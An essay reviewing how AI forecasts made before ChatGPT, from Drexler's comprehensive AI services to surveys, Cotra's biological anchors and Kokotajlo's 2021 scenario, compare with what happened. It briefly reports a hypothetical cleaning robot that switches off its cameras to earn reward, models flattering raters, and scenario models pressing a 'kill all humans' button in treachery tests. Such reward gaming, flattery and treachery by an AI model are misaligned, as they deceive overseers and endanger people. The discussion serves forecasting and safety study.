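In January 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative to both the single agent and the single tool. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI systems as products that people create through research and development to perform tasks, which he called services. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so he expected AI to gradually automate it too, with each improvement making the next service easier to develop. Eventually the services together could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, including develop a new service when someone needs one. He called this "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS.

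This could happen without any single system rewriting itself or wanting anything. Agents would be one class of product among many. In his 2019 review, *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence*, Scott Alexander imagines a superintelligent Google Translate that easily handles hundreds of languages and multilingual puns. It would still be a translation app, with no wish to take over the world or even to become better at translating.

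Drexler had practical reasons to expect this. Engineers already built large systems from parts with defined jobs, which people could inspect and replace. He saw nothing valuable that a single all-purpose agent would provide and a set of services would not. He also hoped that developers would choose services because they seemed safer. In his slides for a talk that month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) described the approach as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the descriptive part can be scored as a forecast.

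OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after the report. Four years later, Drexler reviewed his report section by section in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He thought the abstract model fitted reality quite well, although the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one general technology was translating, summarising, conversing, writing code and answering medical questions.

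Negroponte made the same mistake in 1995, and it also affected Drexler's reasoning. Drexler had argued that a single general agent would be too complicated because developers would have to pack so many functions into it. Language models did combine those functions in one system, and in his reassessment Drexler concedes that this weakens his argument significantly, though not decisively. He also concedes that general agents may be easier to achieve than he had thought and that developers would probably build them.

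Other parts of the report held up better. Drexler had argued that an AI can have broad knowledge of the world and still stick to a limited task, as a translation system does. He had separated learning from acting, and language models learn a great deal without acting, which counts against Gwern's argument about intelligence. He also expected machine learning to build models of human approval from large amounts of text and video, which could then guide other AI systems. The reassessment reports that "This has happened". That seems fair, since RLHF uses a model of people's approval during training, although that model learns from ratings that people give for the purpose as well as from existing text.

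Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) argues that Drexler's 2019 report left out foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Barnett's impression from the report was that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. That makes sense while training is cheap. Once it costs many millions to teach a model language and general knowledge, it is much cheaper to give one model a little extra training for each task than to start again. Bostrom had come close to this point in 2014, when he argued that an economy has too many tasks, changing too fast, for programmers to write special software for each.

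Barnett concluded that Drexler's model "just needs an update". A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* thought this was too generous. The commenter argued that AI was moving toward one huge system acting as a unified entity, and that GPT-4 was already more unified than Drexler's writing would suggest.

They disagree partly about what to count. GPT-4 had a single set of weights, which goes against Drexler. But in 2023 it ran as a vast number of separate conversations that shared no information with each other, so it was not much like a single entity with one plan. The commenter was right about the product itself, since people now take nearly every kind of request to the same assistant.

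### Robots, a user and an agent

Researchers who wanted to run experiments needed something more concrete than a superintelligence. In 2016 they usually chose an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards. The method was exciting at the time because AlphaGo, which used it, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol that March.

In June 2016 OpenAI, then six months old, published a short list of technical goals. One was to get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework, and another was to build a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games. A third was to build an agent that could perform a complex task described in ordinary language and ask for clarification if the request was ambiguous. OpenAI said no promising algorithms yet existed for carrying on a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions.

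The language goal describes a good part of what OpenAI later sold, including the ability to ask clarifying questions. But it was one of several goals, and nothing in the list suggested that it would get further than the robot. OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube in 2019, and by mid-2021 it had disbanded its robotics team. Because the list set out aims, it shows what OpenAI considered worth attempting more than what it expected to ship.

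*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in the same week. Its six authors included Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and John Schulman, who later led work on ChatGPT. They explained five kinds of accident through an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- If it earns rewards for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own cameras.
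- It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and it cannot ask its owner about every object.
- It should try out new ways of mopping, but never with a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits that it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was an illustration, and the authors meant the problems to apply to machine learning in general. But the choice of a robot still shows which systems they thought most needed attention. They wrote that systems that only make recommendations to people can do relatively limited harm, while systems that directly control something in the world can do damage that people may be unable to correct. They expected AI to become more autonomous, so it made sense to study a machine that acts. Several of the problems also apply to chat. For example, a model that tells its raters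 what they want to hear is exploiting its reward, much as the robot does when it switches off its cameras.

By 2018 some researchers were describing AI more abstractly, as an agent rather than a robot. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Jan Leike and five colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed a way to create agents that behave as their user intends. The user gives feedback on what an agent does, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model, so the user doesn't have to judge every attempt.

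The authors proposed that other agents help the user judge work that is too long or too difficult to judge alone. In their example, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Instead of reading each draft in full, the user gets help from other agents that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. The proposal assumes that judging work is usually easier than producing it.

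If the agent is a language model and its action is a reply, the method in the paper is close to how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. The paper therefore came nearer to the training method than anything Bostrom or Drexler wrote, but it specified almost nothing about the product. It described one agent serving one user, who also supplies the feedback. OpenAI instead hired people to rate ChatGPT's replies, and millions of other people used the assistant whose character those raters helped shape.

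### The forms side by side

The table scores each form against the five features, and dashes mean the same as before. Yudkowsky's reply has no row because he was criticising a design and didn't predict one of his own.

| Form | Kind of claim | Free conversation | One general model | Trained persona | Open hosted access | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool, 2012 | forecast and recommendation | – | yes | no | – | no |
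| Bostrom's oracle, 2014 | possibility | one question at a time | yes | truthful, may refuse | no | no |
| Bostrom's genie, 2014 | possibility | commands | yes | "super-butler" | – | yes |
| Bostrom's sovereign, 2014 | possibility | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Gwern's agent, 2016 | forecast | – | – | – | – | yes |
| OpenAI's goals, 2016 | research aims | yes | no, several projects | – | – | yes |
| Cleaning robot, 2016 | illustration | no | no | no | – | yes |
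| User and agent, 2018 | research proposal | – | – | trained on the user's feedback | – | yes |
| Drexler's services, 2019 | forecast and recommendation | – | no | – | – | within set tasks |

Only three rows contain outright forecasts. Karnofsky was right that the first widely used general AI would leave it to people to act, and Drexler was right that companies would sell AI as services for people to direct. Gwern was right about the direction AI development took after that, but none of the three described a conversation with a helpful character.

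The "yes" entries for a general model are less impressive than they seem, because Bostrom and Karnofsky were writing about general intelligence and so took no risk in assuming generality. Drexler did take a risk by predicting that generality would come from a collection of specialised systems, and he was wrong.

Nobody in the table predicted that AI would be open to the public. The research papers were about training methods and had no need to mention customers. Bostrom had thought more about access, and the danger he saw in an oracle's answers was a reason to keep the public from using it. OpenAI had a similar worry in 2020 but opened ChatGPT to the public in 2022.

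## How good were the forecasts of capability made before ChatGPT?

Forecasters mostly foresaw the direction of progress but misjudged its speed. Years before ChatGPT, many expected software to write school essays, answer open-ended questions and produce simple code within about a decade. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 tended to greatly underestimate progress over the next few years. Few foresaw how much faster AI would progress in language than in robotics.

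These forecasts are easier to mark than Bostrom's castes or Drexler's services, because the forecasters attached dates and probabilities to particular tasks.

### What machine-learning researchers expected in 2016

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, and her colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them, or 21%, responded. They gave dates for 32 milestones, though each person saw only part of the list and one milestone got just 24 answers.

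The questions covered only capability. Respondents had to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would want to. The closest task on the list to a chat assistant was working as a telephone banking operator, serving customers as well as a human would without annoying them more. Respondents did not have to say whether one program would do several of these tasks.

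The table shows the year by which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of success, in the 2016 survey and when Grace repeated it in 2022. The dates and the verdicts in the last column come from Alexander's June 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly*, so "not yet" means not by June 2023.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | First achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
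| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not yet |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop assistant | 2021–22 | 2027 | not yet |
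| Match the best students in the Putnam maths contest | 2051 | 2027 | not yet |
| Write a best-selling novel | 2046 | 2032 | not yet |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top maths journal | 2066 | 2037 | not yet |

Alexander thought the 2016 group had judged the overall pace "just right". By his count, they were too early on six milestones and too late on six. The only result outside their 90% range was Angry Birds, which AI had not mastered even though they had been 90% sure it would have by then. He was especially impressed by their forecast that AI would be able to write an essay in 2023, the year he thought it managed to.

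The essay forecast looks less impressive in Grace's paper, which gives 2026. Her team phrased the questions in two ways. In one version, respondents named the year by which a task had an even chance of being feasible. In the other, they gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years, which often produced later dates. The paper averages the two versions, while Alexander used only the first. The wording made an even bigger difference to forecasts about all human work. Respondents expected machines to do "every task" better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but the date was 2138 when the question was about automating every occupation. Most of them had probably never worked out an answer before they received the questionnaire.

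In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) graded the same forecasts with a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The experts got 0.21. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29). Their forecasts implied that about nine milestones would be met by February 2023, and Levermore counted ten. The pace they expected was therefore about right on average, although they scored only modestly better than someone answering 50% every time.

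Levermore did not count the history essay among the ten. A reader of his analysis had a history teacher mark a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, and it got 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not a high grade. One scorer treats this milestone as the experts' best forecast and another counts it as a miss, so small differences in these scores don't mean much.

Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, agreed in Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* that the 2016 experts were reasonably well calibrated. But she noticed that language and programming had advanced faster than they expected, while games and robotics had advanced more slowly. Alexander's table also shows this pattern. Most of the milestones that came years early involved language or code, and most of the overdue ones involved games or laundry.

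Alexander and Cotra looked at the same answers. Alexander added up all the milestones, so essays and code that came early cancelled out robots that came late. His approach is reasonable for judging whether experts are too optimistic about AI in general. Cotra's is more useful for choosing what kind of AI to prepare for, because that choice depends on which abilities will come first.

### The same questions in 2022

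Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022, ending less than four months before ChatGPT came out. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses from about 4,271 researchers contacted, a 17% response rate. The survey's definition of human-level AI included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents gave human-level AI an even chance of being feasible by 2059, two years earlier than the 2016 group had.

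Their forecasts for particular tasks were much worse. They predicted that several milestones were still years away when AI had already reached them. For example, a program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median forecast was 2027. Alexander wondered whether people had assumed the survey wouldn't ask about things AI could already do, so he checked five milestones that nobody had reached when the survey closed and that his judges thought ChatGPT then met. The experts had expected these to take between four and ten years.

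The judges may have been generous. ChatGPT often made up facts in 2022, so it probably did not answer factual questions better than an expert with internet access. But a stricter judge would still have to explain the poker and programming answers. OpenAI had also released the more capable GPT-4 by March 2023.

Alexander suspected that respondents choose a number of years that sounds sensible rather than working out a date. A problem that seems hard but solvable might sound like ten years' work whenever someone asks. If this habit explained all the answers, every date would have moved six years later between the surveys. If experts had stable views and no news to react to, no date would have moved. The median date moved three years later. The habit could explain why the 2016 group did well and the 2022 group did badly despite answering in much the same way, since ten years was a decent guess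 in 2016 but a poor one in 2022.

The experts also had little idea which tasks AI would master first. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they predicted in 2022 and the actual order. The 2016 group had done somewhat better. When Levermore randomly swapped their dates among the milestones, the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. But he tried only one shuffle, and the experts could have beaten it by a lot just by knowing that poker is easier than research mathematics.

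### A contest to predict test scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform whose users earn money for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best scores that any AI system would have reached on standard tests, or benchmarks, by the end of June in each of the next four years. Asking about scores avoided most of the room for argument that surveys leave about whether AI has reached a milestone.

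| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | solve problems from high-school maths contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | answer multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | recognise what is happening in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | recognise pictures that someone has altered to fool it | 70.4% | 66.6% |

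When Steinhardt's group introduced the MATH and MMLU tests, the best systems scored about 7% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. The 2022 results on both tests were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Results fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, which measures how well models resist inputs designed to fool them.

The size of the miss on MATH was partly luck. Planned Obsolescence points out that Google published Minerva, the record-breaking model, one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%, so if the deadline had been two days earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. A single paper can cause a jump like this even though, according to scaling laws, a model's error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power.

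The longer-range forecasts were too low by more than luck can explain. The Hypermind forecasters expected about 52% accuracy on MATH by 2025, and Steinhardt was amazed that they expected so much. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the low forecasts, even though the average prize was about $20 per question. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50% even by 2026. Steinhardt's own expectations in 2021 were lower than Hypermind's, and he believed most of his colleagues would have predicted even less progress, although hardly any of them had written their predictions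 down.

His forecasts soon improved. In July 2022 he published forecasts for the following summer, and the actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had considered each likely source of improvement separately, such as larger models and better prompts. It seems possible to forecast scores on a familiar benchmark a year ahead with some skill, at least after getting one forecast badly wrong.

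### The persuasion tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 predicting AI progress, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other, with prizes for good arguments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

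The organisers have since scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had placed on what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
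| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025. The tournament's participants had ample warning about progress in mathematics. Minerva came out while the tournament was running, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a reason not to underestimate progress again.

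The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So they weren't sceptical of all new technology. On average, individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. Those rules do well on questions about things that rarely happen or change slowly, so they have less of an advantage on AI benchmarks.

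The superforecasters' median date for general AI was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The target was a single system that could pass as human during two hours of hostile questioning, answer questions in many fields, pass programming interviews and quickly learn an old Atari game. The system did have to converse, but only as a test, as in Turing's proposal, and the question gave forecasters no reason to think about who would want to talk to it. Only nine AI specialists answered, so their median, also 2046, deserves little weight.

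### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra tried to replace this sort of guesswork with a model. Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI With Biological Anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using biology as a guide. One anchor starts from the computing power of a human brain, and another from all the computation that animal brains have done over the course of evolution. A weighted average combines the anchors.
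2. Reduce this requirement each year, because better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computation.
3. Estimate how much computation a developer can buy each year, given falling chip prices and rising budgets.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The median answer was about 2052. In February 2026, Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He drew on a report card by John Crox that compared the model and a later version by Tom Davidson with figures the research group Epoch collected from 2020 to 2025.

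In 2020, Cotra predicted fairly accurately how much more developers would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper. That is impressive, because it meant predicting the boom in data centres. The tournament participants had two more years of evidence, but they thought the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million.

She greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. Her model had them improving by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%, so the same computation did about three times as much each year as the year before. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7, and tripling every year to 243.

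Cotra's model implied that developers' effective computing power, which combines computation with algorithmic progress, would grow 3.6 times a year. By Epoch's figures, it grew 10.7 times a year. Over five years, the first rate gives an increase of about 600 times and the second about 140,000 times. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's version of the model gives a date of 2030. Hadshar notes that Cotra's original put the chance that enough computation would be affordable by then at about 8%.

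The error came largely from one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months through 2019. Cotra suspected that progress toward transformative AI would be slower than on such a narrow, well-defined task, so she assumed a longer halving time. Later research suggested that progress was instead faster at the frontier, where there was far more left to improve, than on an easy task like matching an old result, where researchers had already made most of the available gains. Cotra had written in the report that she had spent the least time on this part.

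One of her critics, the blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two uncertain numbers. He was mainly worried about chip prices and mentioned algorithms only briefly, but his general complaint was right. Yudkowsky objected that some new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander saw no such change by early 2026, though he gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting AI well before 2050.

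Counting the corrected date of 2030 as a success for the 2020 report would be too generous, since Crox had five years of data that Cotra lacked. But her account of what drives progress has held up much better than her date. Even with perfect inputs, the model could not have predicted what form AI would take, because its output is a year. A reader could accept all of it and still imagine the AI as a robot, a research tool inside a laboratory or a chat assistant.

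### Direction, rate and order

People who followed AI capability closely had already accounted for much of the progress by the time ChatGPT arrived. Metaculus has a popular question about when a general AI will be able to pass a Turing test, take a university entrance exam and play a video game. By Alexander's account, the crowd's forecast moved from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, drifted later, and then became sharply earlier around April 2022, when Google published a large language model called PaLM. The forecast barely changed after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

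This suggests that much of the public's astonishment in November 2022 came from ChatGPT's form and accessibility. But researchers were surprised too, so that can't be the full explanation. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited people in the field, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he and many others hadn't expected the leap made by systems like ChatGPT. Planned Obsolescence describes academics who had used the free ChatGPT and were then startled by how well GPT-4 could reason and program.

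Forecasters underestimated the rate of AI progress in 2021 and 2022, but they hadn't always done so. A review published by Open Philanthropy mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The tendency to underestimate progress seems to have appeared when language models began improving unusually quickly, and it continues in some later forecasts. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra reports that one of her January 2026 predictions, about how long a software task AI could handle, already looked too conservative by early March.

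The order in which capabilities would arrive was the hardest thing to predict, and mathematics is the clearest case. The researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to drive trucks by 2027, work in retail by 2031 and outperform surgeons by 2053. They expected publishable mathematical research several years after that, and the 2022 respondents still didn't expect it until 2037. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI was proving dozens of esoteric theorems by mid-2026. The milestone also requires AI to do such work routinely and to choose the theorems itself, so a strict scorer might wait a little longer before counting it as met. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought that prediction had failed too, although when she checked, she found the case less clear than she had assumed.

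## What did the most detailed forecast of 2021 get right about chatbots and assistants?

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* got the broad sequence of products right. Published on 6 August 2021, almost sixteen months before ChatGPT, the story covers each year from 2022 to 2026. In it, AI companies turn their large language models into chatbots in 2022, and AI assistants finally work in 2026. Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would get from chatbots to working assistants, and he expected fewer users and more propaganda than there turned out to be.

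Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as if it had happened, then wrote the most plausible 2023 he could think of, and so on to 2026. He thought most people who write stories about the future choose an ending first and then arrange events to reach it.

A story like this is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it made 35 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance of them all coming true would be about one in 2,500. The claims in this story aren't independent, since each year builds on the one before, so an early mistake could make much of what follows wrong. Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge from his story quickly. At several points he kept an event that seemed implausible to him because he couldn't think of a better one.

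He started from Cotra's biological anchors to estimate computing costs, but assumed that prices and algorithms would improve about 50% faster in the near term than she expected. In his scenario for 2025, better methods have cut the computation needed to train a giant model to a tenth of what it was in 2020. He was right to expect faster improvement than Cotra did, but his adjustment was much too small.

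### Thirteen claims and what happened

Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo year by year in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and several of the verdicts below draw on that interview. Kokotajlo did not sort the claims into these categories, and some would fit in more than one.

| Kind of claim | Year | What the story predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
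| Capability | 2022 | Models trained on images and video as well as text make GPT-3 obsolete | Slightly early: ChatGPT launched with text only, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023 |
| Capability | 2024 | Models reason by writing notes to themselves, but easily get distracted | Right idea, too pessimistic: OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length, that September |
| Capability | 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Too late: Meta's Cicero played at about that level in 2022 |
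| Form | 2022 | Large developers fine-tune models to answer questions and chat | Right |
| Form | 2022 | People dream of assistants that shop online, but early versions aren't very useful | Right: usable ones came in 2025 and 2026 |
| Form | 2025 | Developers turn chat models into agents by training them on games | Wrong: they mainly used coding, maths and web research |
| Form | 2026 | Chatbots and personal assistants have merged, and they do real work | Right: ChatGPT agent combined the two in July 2025 |
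| Deployment mode | 2026 | People download a game-playing companion, with a new version every month | Wrong: the main assistants run on their developers' machines |
| Adoption | 2023 | Revenue repays training costs within about a year | Right: OpenAI was earning over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 |
| Adoption | 2024 | Chatbots have found most of their users, and growth slows | Wrong: ChatGPT kept growing |
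| Adoption | 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Too low: ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users |
| Social effects | 2024–26 | AI propaganda spreads widely and helps split the internet into rival territories | Mostly wrong, as far as anyone can tell |
| Social effects | 2026 | Companies have trained chatbots in how to talk about their feelings | Partly right |

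### How he got to chatbots

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what people could do with the technology they already had, and then what the obvious next step would be. GPT-3 was good at predicting text, so he reasoned that developers could make a chatbot by training such a model further to generate the text people wanted. They could then train the chatbot to write a lot of text on the way to an answer, which is roughly what people now call chain of thought, and to search the web as it worked. After that, they could build scaffolds.

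He called a scaffold a "bureaucracy" because it combines many small jobs into a larger one, as an office does. In one example from the story, the main program receives the command "Buy me a USB stick" and passes it to a "smart buyer" program, itself made of several model calls. The smart buyer searches the web, may compare prices and reviews, and places the order. Another program builds personal websites from the user's files. In the story's 2022, people are excited about such programs, which don't yet work very well.

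Kokotajlo didn't expect each trade or each owner to need a separate assistant, probably because he was reasoning from a model that already existed. Gates and Negroponte had started with the assistant they wanted and then worked out how it might be built.

The chatbots that the forecast describes for 2022 are quite different from ChatGPT. People pay for them because they are fun to talk to, but intellectuals find them shallow, and they aren't much use for anything important. A separate product, the personal assistant, does the useful work until the two begin to merge around 2024. Nobody asks a chatbot whether a cover letter sounds professional until the chapter on 2026, though ChatGPT could help with that on the day it launched.

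The chatbots Kokotajlo forecast for 2022 therefore have two of the five features, free conversation and one general model. They have some personality, but it is meant to be engaging more than dependable. He expected chatbots to start taking useful actions in 2026, which was about right. He was vague about how people would get access to them. His story has no free public website and no launch that surprises the world, only a remark that small businesses will use models from companies such as Google because building their own is too expensive.

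Even Kokotajlo, who had predicted that chatbots would be important, had doubts in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In a review of the story written soon after the launch, he said that a month earlier he had felt "mildly bad" about putting chatbots at its centre. ChatGPT's reception reassured him. He also admitted that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than the ones the public could use.

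### The wrong route to the assistant

In Diplomacy, players negotiate in private, form alliances and often betray each other. Kokotajlo expected developers to build a large pretrained model into a bigger system and use reinforcement learning to train the whole system to play. A system that practises only against other AIs may learn habits that fail against people, so in the story the developers open a website where it can play humans, and a million gamers join. In 2026 the developers apply the same training to more games, which produces a companion that chats about a video game while playing it, and then assistants that do paid work.

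Cicero arrived three years ahead of this schedule but didn't lead to general assistants. Kokotajlo wrote in his review that it was less generalisable than he had expected. He told Collier that it was "kind of cheating" because its opponents didn't know they were facing an AI. He recalled that the developers thought opponents who knew could have tricked it into giving up its position.

The agents of 2025 combined language models with reinforcement learning, as he had predicted, but they practised on maths problems, code and web research. He had joined the two most impressive kinds of AI he knew, an approach he later called too simplistic. He had also ignored the cost. Most video games require a model to process a constant stream of images, which is very expensive, and a ChatGPT that could play Minecraft wouldn't bring in much more money. AI was still fairly clumsy at games in 2026. Planned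 Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, beat Pokémon Red for the first time that May, in about 112,000 steps.

The prediction for 2026 held up even though the Diplomacy step failed and each year of the story depends on the last. There was more than one way to build an assistant, and companies had good reason to keep looking, so the product was easier to foresee than the training that would produce it.

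He did better on a related claim, that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer before answering. Models that reason at length were central to AI progress that year. Collier points out that developers did train some bigger models in 2024, whereas the story includes no substantially bigger ones that year. For 2025, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives a best guess, with very wide uncertainty, that no training run used more computing power than GPT-4.5's, which was released that February.

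The 2025 chapter also describes alignment researchers asking models whether they are aligned and setting traps in which a model could gain by treachery. Some models press a "kill all humans" button and others refuse, and the results are so inconsistent that people can find support for almost any view. Collier thought this had certainly happened a lot in 2025. Few of the safety researchers who pictured oracles or cleaning robots had described experiments like these.

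### Users, propaganda and feelings

Kokotajlo's biggest mistake about adoption probably came from treating chatbots as entertainment. A chatbot that can help with homework, letters and code has many more potential users. In his forecast for 2024, people who enjoy talking to a chatbot already have one, and others are put off by the stereotype of a lonely man who thinks the chatbot is his friend. Growth slows and the hype fades. He told Collier that, if anything, he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through society.

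He overestimated AI propaganda. In the story, language models let Russia and others produce it cheaply. Before an election that Kamala Harris wins, political campaigns also train models on opinion polls, rewarding text that moves readers toward a chosen view. By 2026 the internet has four main territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay in one and absorb its opinions.

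Kokotajlo now says he "basically missed" on propaganda. The technology he described seems feasible, but he suspects he extrapolated too far from the politics of 2021, when many technology companies were openly moderating in favour of the left. Some later became neutral or changed sides. Conservatives did get their own platforms, such as Truth Social, but they didn't need AI to build them. He is still unsure how large AI's effect has been, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

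The section on feelings is more original. Kokotajlo reasoned that millions of users would ask chatbots what it is like to be one. The answers would be inconsistent at first, which would embarrass the companies into adjusting the training. A flat denial of feelings would bore users, and they would find ways around it, such as asking about "anticipation of negative reward" instead of pain. He therefore expected companies to settle for a disclaimer, after which the chatbot could talk about what it found painful or pleasant and how unjust its situation was.

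Companies did begin by having their chatbots deny that they had feelings, and some later moved away from this. Anthropic, which has written a constitution for its Claude models, doesn't want to train them to say they have no feelings, in case that is or becomes false. Kokotajlo says OpenAI still presents ChatGPT more as a tool. He considers his prediction partly right, but thinks he gave too much weight to market forces. Collier argued that Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had acted more from conviction than from commercial pressure.

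### One reader's grades

In February 2025 a member of the online forum LessWrong graded the chapters on 2022 to 2024 using Arb's scale. The grader picked out 35 claims and spent about an hour on them, relying mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search. The claims averaged 1.43 out of 2 for correctness.

| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
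| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

These rows add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong, but the published totals are 19, 8 and 6. The grader had first listed 33 claims and missed two others, which may explain the difference. The rows average 1.34, slightly below the published figure. Either way, more than half the claims were right, and accuracy fell as the story went on.

The grader had the impression that specific technical claims were more accurate than claims about society, and that Kokotajlo had been too cautious about capabilities. The table of thirteen claims fits both impressions. But the grader didn't separate predictions about the form AI would take from predictions about its capabilities, so we can't tell from the scores which Kokotajlo predicted better.

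The grader made 35 judgements in an hour, which is not long, and some of the claims were very loose. "The hype is building" counted as one prediction, just as an estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024 did. The grader thought the claim about slowing user growth was among the worst, while a commenter thought it was exactly right. The grader also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on a sequel, although Lifland didn't check every score. A second grader with no connection to Lifland or Kokotajlo would make the result more convincing.

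### Picking the winner afterwards

People discuss this story because it turned out well. If 200 people had written forecasts in 2021, each with only a 1% chance of being this accurate by luck, there would still be an 87% chance that at least one was, and that is the one people would be reading in 2026. A single success picked out in this way is very weak evidence of how well forecasters do in general.

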